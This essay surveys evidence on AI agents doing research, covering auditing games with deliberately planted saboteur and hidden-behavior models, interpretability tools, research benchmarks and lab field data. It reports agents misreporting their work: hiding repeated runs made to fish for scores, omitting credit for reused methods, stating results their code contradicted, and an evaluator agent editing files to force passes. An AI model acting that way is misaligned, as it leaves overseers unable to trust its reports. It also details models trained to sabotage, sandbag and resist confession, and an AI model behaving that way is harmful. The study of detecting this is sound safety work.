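The March 2025 game is hard to place on METR's curve because teams played it, whereas METR times individuals. A game from January 2026 is more useful because one researcher made the final judgments. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, without teaching them to hide it, and added two harmless versions. An automated auditor held about 2,100 test conversations and wrote reports. The researcher then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and classified all five correctly.

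The human time is therefore at most two hours. METR had estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released shortly before, at 5 hours 20 minutes. If the automated auditor was about as capable, and the slope was 0.6 as for Opus 4.6, the curve predicts a 64% chance of success. The auditor failed the game, because its own report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

One failure is consistent with a 64% chance of success. The prediction may also be too high, because the researcher does the same job in Anthropic's real audits. If a newcomer needed five times as long, predicted success would fall to 41%. The two hours cover only the last step, judging the evidence. A person would have taken far longer to hold the conversations by hand, and the agent did that part well.

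The auditor failed because it lost evidence when summarizing thousands of conversations, many of which showed other odd behavior. Its summaries of individual conversations had almost always flagged the sabotage correctly. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the highest scores, and an agent told to do the same might well have found it too. Treutlein and colleagues also say that the auditor would have succeeded without help if the harmless models had behaved as well as the normal Sonnet 4.5.

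The curve can also be used in reverse, to estimate a task's length from an agent's success rate, but the estimate depends heavily on the setup. For an agent with a two-hour horizon, about that of the best models METR had measured by mid-2025, a 13% success rate corresponds to a task that takes a person between 20 and 50 hours, depending on the slope. That is a plausible length for a game that Anthropic set to teams of researchers. The pooled rate of 42% corresponds to only about three hours for the same game. METR fitted the curve to single attempts, so the curve should not be used to interpret pooled results.

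Tools have a similar effect. NLAs raised agents' success rate from 3% to 13%, the same increase the curve would predict if the task became 7 to 14 times shorter. A horizon for auditing would therefore describe an agent together with its tools, which can matter as much as a year of progress in models.

### Fifty-six models with secrets

One game gives one data point, and people who know the answer cannot play again. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test for agents, *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests, and a habit of giving researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback. They planted each behavior through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models.

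The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. After investigating for 25,000 tokens, it named up to ten possible behaviors, and a run counted as a success if any was right. Each setup had 16 runs per model, or 896 in total.

| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
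| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing how the answer begins, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries from another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

Allowing ten guesses is generous, because an agent can get credit for a correct guess without showing that it knows which one is correct. Choosing between competing hypotheses is a large part of hypothesis testing. Success rates would presumably be lower if agents had to commit to one answer, as a researcher does when writing a paper.

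The three best setups use techniques that agents could also apply by themselves, but success stayed at about 35% when agents had to do so. The best setups did better because a helper model wrote many varied prompts. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion, the agent never tried it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap, meaning that a tool can reveal the answer without the agent finding it. They expect the gap may narrow as agents improve, and the best agents of late 2026 are far more capable than Haiku 4.5.

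Agents also overlooked evidence they already had. One planted behavior was hardcoding the answers to programming tests that the model could not pass honestly. An SAE showed features for the input and output format of competitive programming problems, but agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for hardcoded answers. Another model became more and more enthusiastic during a conversation. The other auditor's summaries described this escalation directly, but agents mistook it for flattery.

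How hard a secret was to find depended heavily on how the model had been trained. Averaged over all the setups, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs when the model had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, and in 22.2% when it had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. The behaviors were the same in both cases, so their length or complexity doesn't explain the difference.

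AuditBench does not include human completion times, so its results cannot go on the curve. Timing people on a few of its 56 models would take little effort compared with timing full investigations, and would cover a range of difficulty that a single game cannot.

### Whether interpretability tools help

The best setups in AuditBench did not use the model's internals. An agent that finds a secret only by questioning the model has shown that it can test hypotheses about behavior. That ability is useful for safety, but it is little evidence of skill at interpretability.

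Tools that read or change the model's activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and had the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training, they lowered success by three to four percentage points. Gains on individual models could be much larger. On a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 of 16 with an SAE, but two of the setups that only prompted the model each succeeded in 15 of 16.

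Activation oracles were among the strongest of these tools in AuditBench. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes them as models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An agent can ask an oracle in plain English whether those activations relate to regulation. With oracles, agents succeeded in 14 of 16 runs on the regulation bias.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) tested tools of this kind on behavior that nobody had planted, and found no such gain. The study collected surprising answers that models gave to ordinary prompts. In one, Gemma-3-27B explained a piece of code and gave the wrong range for a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When an agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake occurred once in 30 attempts. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of working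 through the arithmetic.

The researchers then gave other agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked how likely the change was to affect the behavior. Some agents saw only the conversation. Others could also use activation oracles, an NLA or an SAE up to five times. None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two models under study. The tools also didn't help when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, or after Claude Fable 5 had searched overnight for better prompts and settings for each tool.

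The tools changed the agents' answers, but misled the agents about as often as they helped. They usually revealed the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but almost never a causal link between the two. The NLA's output included such a link for only 0.6% of the changes that actually affected behavior. This is a serious weakness for hypothesis testing, where the agent often already knows what is correlated and needs to know what causes what.

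Agents in the study could read activations but not change them by steering or patching, because an agent that could intervene could have found the answer by experiment. The result is evidence against reading activations as a shortcut to prediction, but it doesn't show whether running causal experiments inside the model would help an agent.

Test results also depend on whether the model explains its own behavior truthfully. If it does, an agent can learn about the behavior by asking, and a tool that seems to help may only be prompting the agent to ask better questions. *Pando* (2026) controls for this with models that give true explanations, false ones or none. Prompting matched or beat every interpretability method when the explanations were true. When they were false or missing, a method that measures how sensitive the output is to each part of the input had an advantage.

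Behavior that does not show up in conversation is even harder to detect. The human auditors in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) looked for models that deliberately performed below their ability, but could not identify them through questioning alone. SAEs revealed some suspicious features, related to errors, hedging and refusal. But *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, a post about the study, says that this quick analysis may have been too subjective.

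The clearest gain for agents still comes from using NLAs on the Haiku model, but that result rests on a single planted goal, in a game where asking the model directly did not work. SAEs did not reliably help in the same experiment. In the 2025 version, SAEs helped only when they had been trained on the planted documents, so using them may have been an indirect way of searching the training data.

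### Planted and natural behavior

Some newer methods leave much less for an agent to investigate. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, planted known behaviors in many copies of a model, then trained a small add-on that makes such copies describe what they have learned. The add-on achieved the best result so far on AuditBench. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested it on another set of seven planted behaviors and found that it missed some entirely and consistently reported wrong ones instead. Their own add-on detected all seven, but it needed the data the model had trained on. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that a little further training on a small, fixed set of examples can expose a hidden behavior even when its trigger is unknown.

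These methods could make audits much faster, but they take advantage of the way researchers plant secrets. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that brief training on one behavior changes a small and readable part of the model's activity. A tendency that developed gradually throughout training may be more spread out. Researchers who plant a secret also have an almost identical model without it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tests auditing tools on a model's activations and on how those activations differ from the original model's. Auditors of a natural behavior will often have no such clean comparison.

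Planted secrets are in one way harder to uncover than many natural quirks, because most of the models in these games were trained specifically to resist questioning. The agents that collected surprising behaviors for Karvonen and colleagues tested hypotheses about natural behavior with very little human labor, and they needed only to edit prompts and rerun them. An agent ran 5 to 15 such experiments for each behavior, at a cost of about $1 to $2, and the project produced thousands of explanations. Karvonen and colleagues think many of the explanations are partly wrong, though, and none of them describes what happens inside the model.

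A real case from Anthropic resembles the Lisbon question and shows what the remaining work involves. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. For one prompt that mentioned vodka, NLA descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker even before the word "vodka" appeared. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. In five such conversations, each with a different language, the model represented the language it would switch to well before using it.

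An agent could have run those tests in minutes. But the researchers also inferred that some training examples might pair a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. No organizer had told them there was a single cause, or that it was in the data.

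## Agents on research engineering and on complete studies

Tracing Opus 4.6's language switching back to its training data took several short tasks, and the result of each determined the next. Few experiments have given agents an interpretability project like this, so most of the evidence comes from general machine learning research, on tasks that range from speeding up a program to writing a conference paper.

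### Research engineering with a score

METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, gives people and agents the same seven research engineering problems and the same amount of time. One problem is to speed up code for graphics processors, and another is to repair the damaged embedding described earlier. A program scores each solution on a scale where the starting code gets 0 and a strong reference solution gets 1. Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts, and 24% matched or beat the reference.

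With two hours per problem, the best agents of 2024 scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. Extra time helped the agents less, even though they could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people. One agent wrote graphics code that ran faster than any expert's.

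Agents can now beat experts who have up to eight hours to work on some problems of this type. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior that public benchmarks can measure, including deception and flattery. An agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model with it for about 30 minutes, and used the benchmark scores to improve the method. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and the agents' best methods outperformed theirs. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas as a starting point did not help. Because the comparison uses the agents' best methods, it doesn't show that a typical run would beat a typical researcher.

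Agents do not always improve on good human or automated work, even with a clear score. In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, models try to cut the time it takes to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy. Neither Claude Opus 4.8 nor GPT-5.5 could improve on the existing record of 1.98 seconds, so the experimenters started them from a slower solution. The title's "specification gaming" means satisfying the wording of a task while missing its purpose, which is a risk whenever a program does the scoring.

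### Reproducing published studies

PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests whether agents can reproduce 20 papers from a leading machine learning conference, writing all the code from scratch. The papers' authors helped write the scoring guides, which divide the work into 8,316 separately graded items. The best agent at the time, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21%.

For three of the papers, OpenAI also had people with PhD-level training in machine learning attempt the work. After 48 hours, they scored 41.4%, counting the best of three attempts, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1 on the same papers. o1 led at first but made little progress after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day. Most of the models OpenAI tested often stopped early, treating the work as finished or a problem as unsolvable.

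Those scores are now mainly of historical interest. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that agents reproduce published research far better than they did two years ago.

One of the 20 papers is an interpretability study of how preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, makes GPT-2 less toxic. The study found that the training left the components that promote toxic text in place but changed the model's activations so that they bypassed those components. An agent that reproduces the study has to write the code and carry out the interventions, which is real interpretability work. But the paper supplies the explanation and the choice of experiments, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence that the agent could do a full investigation.

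### Inventing a training method

In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, agents have to come up with the method themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first test, in which agents had to invent a way to further train a language model and beat a strong existing method. Owen and Bye compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-invented method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and no internet access.

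On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it slowed training, and with equal training time the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from older methods Sol already knew. Owen (2026), in the full report of the same name, puts Fable 5's gain at about 2%, too small to be useful.

The agents' own accounts were more favorable. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a high score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its repeats out. Both write-ups also gave detailed descriptions of mechanisms that contributed little, while barely acknowledging the earlier work behind them. An interpretability agent could similarly mislead its readers by trying a circuit on many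 prompts and reporting only the ones where it worked.

Epoch then tested newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO. It did not mention the method, although it had searched the starting code for its name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several negative experiments. No model matched the original result, even when Epoch supplied the paper. A lack of ideas therefore can't be the whole problem, since the models also struggled to make a known good idea work.

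This was only one invention, and another might have been easier or harder to match. Owen and Bye also say that recent models do far better on the task than models from a year earlier would have.

### Two unpublished questions

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions and no scoring program. Each was the central question of an unpublished paper submitted to NeurIPS, a top machine learning conference. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, graphics processors for experiments and full internet access. They could not look up the papers' findings, which were not yet online. The papers' authors then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

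One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. This question is closer to interpretability, because steering is one way to control a persona. The other was how to build a detector for data unlike what a tabular data model was built to handle. The agent looked for signals of such data inside the model.

The reviewers gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Yet the agents had done all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, and one agent repaired four rented machines that kept crashing. Before the study, nine of the eleven collaborators surveyed had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches.

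The agents ran into trouble when they tested those hypotheses. The personas agent had planned to explore for 42 hours and compare three methods. The first method gave some basic positive results, so the agent dropped the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The detector agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, using data in which it had created the changes artificially. It then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a huge leap". The agent had about 110 hours left but never looked for another approach.

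An interpretability agent could easily make the same mistake. It might test six features that seem related to deception, find that none of them predicts when a model lies, and conclude that the model has no internal sign of lying, which would not follow even if all the experiments were correct.

Both agents could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which did not recommend acceptance in any of about fifteen rounds. It also raised many of the points that the human reviewers made later. For the detector paper, it noted that the failure of six hand-designed statistics did not show that others would fail. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims but did not change the experiments that had caused the problem. The reviewer listed its most serious objections alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight.

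They gave too much weight to one outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also concludes that this reviewer cannot be trusted on its own. The stricter reviews suggest that agents may be able to recognize poor research before they can produce good research. If so, developers could use AI reviews to train better research agents. But because both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the strict reviewers were distinguishing good papers from bad ones or would have rejected any paper.

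Neither agent used half of its model budget. One declared its paper complete even though the draft had been rejected and several hours remained, when a person would probably have kept working on it. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that agents have a poor sense of how much they can do in a given number of hours because they learned from text by people, who work much more slowly.

The write-ups were hard to follow but more honest than those in Epoch's test. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to tell a better story. The personas agent tested a rival steering method with the same training budget, and the result overturned the agent's own main claim. Subagents misreported results five times, but the main agents caught every case. The write-ups may have been more honest because these agents had no numerical score to raise, though the two studies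 also used different models and instructions.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector study with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, in case their original software had held the agents back. Sol improved on the earlier attempt by finding a real dataset in which the data had changed. But it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, leaving only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. It again ran experiments that were too small, and it made no original contribution.

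Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The core team is also known for doubting that AI research will soon accelerate out of control, which could have influenced the design and interpretation. A more basic limitation is that no human researcher tried to answer the questions in six days. The original studies took months, so a person given six days might also have written a paper that reviewers rejected. However, the reviewers objected mainly to the choice of data and the reasoning, and the agents had time and money left to improve both.

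### A research group's own work

Epoch AI has also tested agents on smaller pieces of its everyday work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded the results by the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In the October round, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would still have rejected or revised the work on every task.

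In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot study of other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. In a circuit experiment, an agent could similarly disable the wrong attention head because of a coding error and report that the intended head didn't matter.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people,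 which is a reason not to let an agent decide when its own study is good enough.

If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in about a month. Scores like these can understate the remaining work, because agents may meet the easier requirements first. But agents already do some tasks well enough to use. Epoch had already removed basic chart-making from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

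### Interpretability studies, rerun

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, checked 30 interpretability studies by rerunning their code. In ten, an agent tried to replicate a published result. In another ten, an agent worked on an open question, such as which circuit detects sarcasm. Human researchers produced the other ten.

Their evaluator, MechEvalAgent, is an agent built on Claude Code. It checks a study for coherence, meaning that the plan, code, results and conclusions agree. To check reproducibility, it runs the code and has a new agent repeat the study without seeing the report. To check generalization, it uses the finding to make predictions about another model, new data or a related task, and tests those predictions.

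More than 90% of the studies failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. These rates are high partly because each study faced many checks, and MechEvalAgent evaluated it three times and recorded a failure if any of the three evaluations found one. People did a third of the studies and made mistakes similar to the agents'. One of their repositories lacked the code for two experiments reported in the paper, and another contained a notebook that wouldn't open. The 90% figure therefore doesn't measure the failure rate for agents alone or the share of studies that reached a wrong conclusion.

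Results on single checks are easier to interpret. In seven of the 30 studies (23%), the conclusion lacked sufficient justification. In 23%, which may include some of the same studies, the code did not do what the plan called for. The table shows four problems from the agents' studies.

| Subject | What the agent reported | What the check found |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects (replication) | The results "strongly support" the hypothesis | The circuit kept −4.2% of the model's performance |
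| Acronyms (replication) | A correlation of 0.66 | The agent had used only the first 20 examples, and the full dataset gave 0.72 |
| Unanswerable questions (open) | The circuit is important | Disabling it had only 0.73 times the effect of disabling random components |
| Instructions in several languages (open) | A neuron with an average effect of +0.13 | The figure came from the translation task alone |

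A faithful circuit for indirect objects would have kept close to 100%, but this one slightly favored the wrong name. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published conclusion and wrote it down despite its own result. In the acronym study, the agent instead understated its result by using only part of the data. Someone who read only the report would have missed either error.

In *MechEvalAgent*, an earlier post, Bai, Holtzman and Tan (2025) describe agents that claimed to have disabled components to test their role, although the code showed that they hadn't. They conclude that the agents knew the vocabulary of interpretability but not what each procedure is meant to establish. All of these studies date from February 2026 or earlier, so current agents may make fewer such mistakes.

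Three of the researchers repeated the evaluations by hand and found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent had caught 67 of these, and it found 51 more that the researchers had missed. Most of the problems that only the researchers found required a judgment about interpretation or scope. Agreement with the researchers was more than 80% for the full version of MechEvalAgent. It averaged about 45% for two limited versions, one that could read the files but not run the code and one that read only the report.

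Checking a study took a person 2.2 hours on average. At that rate, reviewing 100 agent-written studies would take 220 hours, less than half of one 480-hour project. MechEvalAgent usually needed under 30 minutes to check an agent's study, so software could do much of this work. It would need supervision, because early versions sometimes edited a study's files to justify a pass, even though their instructions forbade it. These checks also don't cover whether a study was worth doing, so an agent could pass them all with a correct and reproducible answer to an unimportant question.

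### Length and judgment

The software curve would predict that both papers would be rejected. On that curve, even GPT-6 Astra has at most an 18% chance of succeeding at a full investigation, and Opus 4.8, which wrote both papers, is an older model. At 18%, two attempts would both fail about two times in three. The two failures are therefore little evidence of whether the agents failed because the projects were too long, and how they failed is more informative.

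Some of the problems did seem to come from the length of the runs. Kirgis and colleagues' agents acknowledged the rules about exploration time and page limits early on but later ignored them. Their software periodically summarized earlier work to make room for more, and instructions can get lost in those summaries. Better memory could fix this without making the agents better at science.

The most damaging decisions, however, came within the first 5 to 14 hours of a six-day project. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an agent can do in five hours what might take a person weeks. Mistakes on short tasks are better evidence. GPT-6 Astra misread the results of a single pilot study, and Opus 5 made its mistake with the Portuguese feature in a task limited to an hour. Agents also complete some long projects when they can easily check whether the result works. In an earlier experiment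 by some of the same researchers, an agent running on Opus 4.6 built and released an iPhone app by itself.

Length probably matters mostly because longer studies contain more decisions that nobody can check quickly. Suppose a study needs 20 such decisions, one uncorrected mistake ruins it, and an agent gets each decision right 90% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the agent completes a sound study only 12% of the time, although it would look reliable on any single decision. If it noticed and reversed half of its mistakes, the success rate would rise to 36%. A single mistake is less likely to ruin a real study, but the calculation shows why failing to backtrack does so much damage, and how poor judgment could be mistaken for an inability to handle long studies.

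An agent with a longer software horizon will not necessarily make these decisions better. METR has no horizon for its judgment tasks. In Epoch's November test, the two models with roughly equal scores on its general capability index differed by 17 points on real work.

None of these experiments tested agents on choosing the question, the first step of a full investigation. The original authors wrote the questions for Kirgis and colleagues' agents, and Epoch told its agents what kind of method to invent. The closest evidence comes from the personas agent, which changed its question as it worked. David Africa, who reviewed its paper, observed that its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

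A researcher could supply some of the missing judgment. Someone who looked at the personas project after five hours could have sent the agent back to the two methods it hadn't tried. Kirgis and colleagues did not test this because they wanted to know what the agents could do alone. But an agent that only does the engineering would save less time than its speed suggests. Kapoor and Narayanan make this point in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the study, by citing Amdahl's law, under which the slowest part of a process limits how much the whole can speed up. If engineering takes half the time in an interpretability project and agents make it 100 times faster, the whole project goes only about twice as fast.

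## What agents do inside working laboratories

Researchers at AI companies supply that missing judgment every day. They choose which tasks to give agents, and they can step in when a run goes wrong. Some companies now publish field data, meaning measurements of agents on this work instead of on benchmark tasks. Very little of the data concerns interpretability, but much of the work it covers is similar, such as running experiments on neural networks and finding out why an experiment failed.

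### Delegated tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI published two reports on how its researchers use coding agents, both titled *Research acceleration* (2026), in September and November. The November report estimates how often agents finish a task without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

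These lengths are estimates. For the September report, OpenAI had an AI classifier examine researchers' sessions and judge whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a human would need and left out those with an uncertain outcome. It updated the method for the November comparison, so some details may differ. If it still leaves out uncertain outcomes, the success rates mostly describe work with a clear result. Interpretability often produces results that nobody can quickly judge right or wrong, such as a plausible role for an attention head, and the rates would be of little use for estimating how well agents do that work.

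In the six months before the September report, people also intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so counting only unassisted successes would have cut the success rate by more than half.

Success depended heavily on the kind of work. From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. OpenAI classifies its research with a scheme from Epoch AI. Most interpretability would belong in the scheme's category for analyzing experiments and models, but EconoTimes gives no success rate for that category.

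### Better agents or better delegation

In October, agents had a 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours, higher than their 23% in March on tasks half as long. If success falls as tasks get longer, the length of task that agents could complete at a success rate between 23% and 35% at least doubled in seven months.

METR's logistic curve gives a rougher but more detailed estimate. The estimates in the table come from fitting the curve to the two success rates for each month, counting every task in the shorter group as 2.8 hours long and every task in the longer group as 5.7 hours long.

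| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

The 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6, doubling every five months. That is somewhat slower than the 3.6-month doubling time reported for METR's recent tasks. The 80% horizon barely changed. A curve with two parameters always fits two points exactly, so the fit doesn't test whether the curve is right. Both 80% horizons are also far shorter than the shortest tasks in the data.

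The improvement may not come entirely from better agents. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegated, and success rates differ so much between kinds of work that such a change could have a large effect. For example, if agents' success rates stayed at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on everything else, increasing monitoring from none to 39% of delegated tasks would raise the overall success rate from 25% to 46%. The September report did find that agents' work on monitoring runs had grown notably since January.

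Other changes in delegation would have lowered the success rate. OpenAI found that researchers were increasingly delegating higher-level and longer tasks, and people who trust an agent more will probably give it harder problems of any length. Over the same months, models also improved on benchmarks, where nobody could pick easier tasks for them. Better agents therefore probably explain a good part of the rise, although it is not certain that the field horizon doubled.

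Researchers delegated more to agents. In October they ran agents for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Median daily use per researcher would have cost $2,400 at OpenAI's public prices. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months. But runtime and spending only measure activity, and the survey respondents didn't have to make the trade they were asked about.

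OpenAI's researchers still complained about agents' research judgment and about "AI slop". Very little of what agents wrote between January and August was high-level planning, although this may partly be because a plan is much shorter than a program. In interviews, researchers said people came up with the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. The interviews do not establish how much people contributed to those insights, but they are some evidence that agents have begun to help with ideas as well as engineering.

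### The gap between benchmarks and field data

Naam argues that field data like these contradict the best-known charts of AI progress, in part because benchmarks favor clean tasks over messy ones. In addition to the same-model comparison described earlier, Naam compared the best benchmark performance on 1 September 2026 with OpenAI's and Google's internal measurements. The benchmark time horizon, estimated at 26.7 hours at 80% reliability, was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies field horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

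The 12 minutes agree well with the 13 to 16 minutes in the table, so Naam's reading of the OpenAI data seems sound. The benchmark side is weaker because it is the reconstruction described earlier, which relies on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a combination of scores from many benchmarks. Naam addresses the objection that the ECI may not be the right index for this. Using the rough estimates given earlier for GPT-6 Astra instead, a benchmark horizon of 4 hours at 80% would be about 20 times OpenAI's, and one of 40 hours at 50% would be about 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes in the table. These gaps are still large, but much smaller than a factor of 133.

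Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends would predict. The table shows the same slow growth at 80% but not at 50%. Whether field progress looks slow therefore depends on the reliability threshold, and a high threshold is especially sensitive to failures unrelated to task length.

Some of these failures come from impossible tasks, another objection in Naam's article. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug in a system it cannot reach, or to find an effect that doesn't exist. METR removes or repairs tasks that nobody could complete, but people at work don't know in advance which tasks are impossible. If 10% of the tasks in each group were impossible, agents' October horizon on the rest would be about 3 hours at a 50% success rate and 26 minutes at 80%. If 20% were impossible, it would be about 4 hours at 50% and 44 minutes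 at 80%. That would reduce the 20-fold gap to between 5-fold and 10-fold, so impossible tasks are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The rest of the gap may arise because the two sides count different people's hours. METR uses times from newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as insiders on METR's own code. OpenAI's estimates may refer to people who already know the work. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a related study of Codex by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, estimated the length of requests by the time an experienced human would need. If the research reports did something similar, a field horizon of 2.2 hours would correspond to 11 to 40 hours for a newcomer, which would remove most or all of the gap at 50%. Naam could then be right that agents replace only short pieces of an experienced researcher's work, and METR's horizons could still be accurate for the people it timed.

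For circuits, the field data are probably the better guide, because Anthropic's estimate of a few hours to understand a traced circuit also came from people who knew the method well. OpenAI's October curve predicts unassisted success on 37–52% of tasks that take two to five hours. That is closer to the 38–70% obtained earlier by converting those hours into a newcomer's time than to the 78–86% that the benchmark curve gave for GPT-6 Astra. The field data cannot show whether explaining a circuit is more like monitoring a training run or writing inference code. On the October curve, tasks would have to become about 40 times longer for success to drop from 79% to 25%, so the kind of work could easily matter more than the difference between two hours and five.

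### Anthropic's measurements and METR's assessment

Naam also considers the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Anthropic has not published comparable success rates, but its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

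*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) reports that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned a level of automation. The 26% figure weights tasks by human working time, so thousands of quick jobs cannot dominate it. More than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration with AI, but none was fully autonomous.

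This figure is a share of the work, not a success rate, so an agent that fails twice and succeeds on the third prompt might still count as having led the task. Anthropic also relied on Claude to judge its own contribution, and a systematic error in those judgments would affect both the level and the trend. Asking staff instead would not clearly be better. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey of model use and found that the survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

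Another Anthropic experiment tested judgment more directly. It took difficult points in real research sessions and checked whether Claude could choose a better next step than the researcher had. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Kirgis and colleagues' agents went wrong at points like these by dropping promising methods too early. But a single choice is easier than a whole project, because the researcher has already done the work leading up to the choice and the agent does not have to work around its own earlier mistakes.

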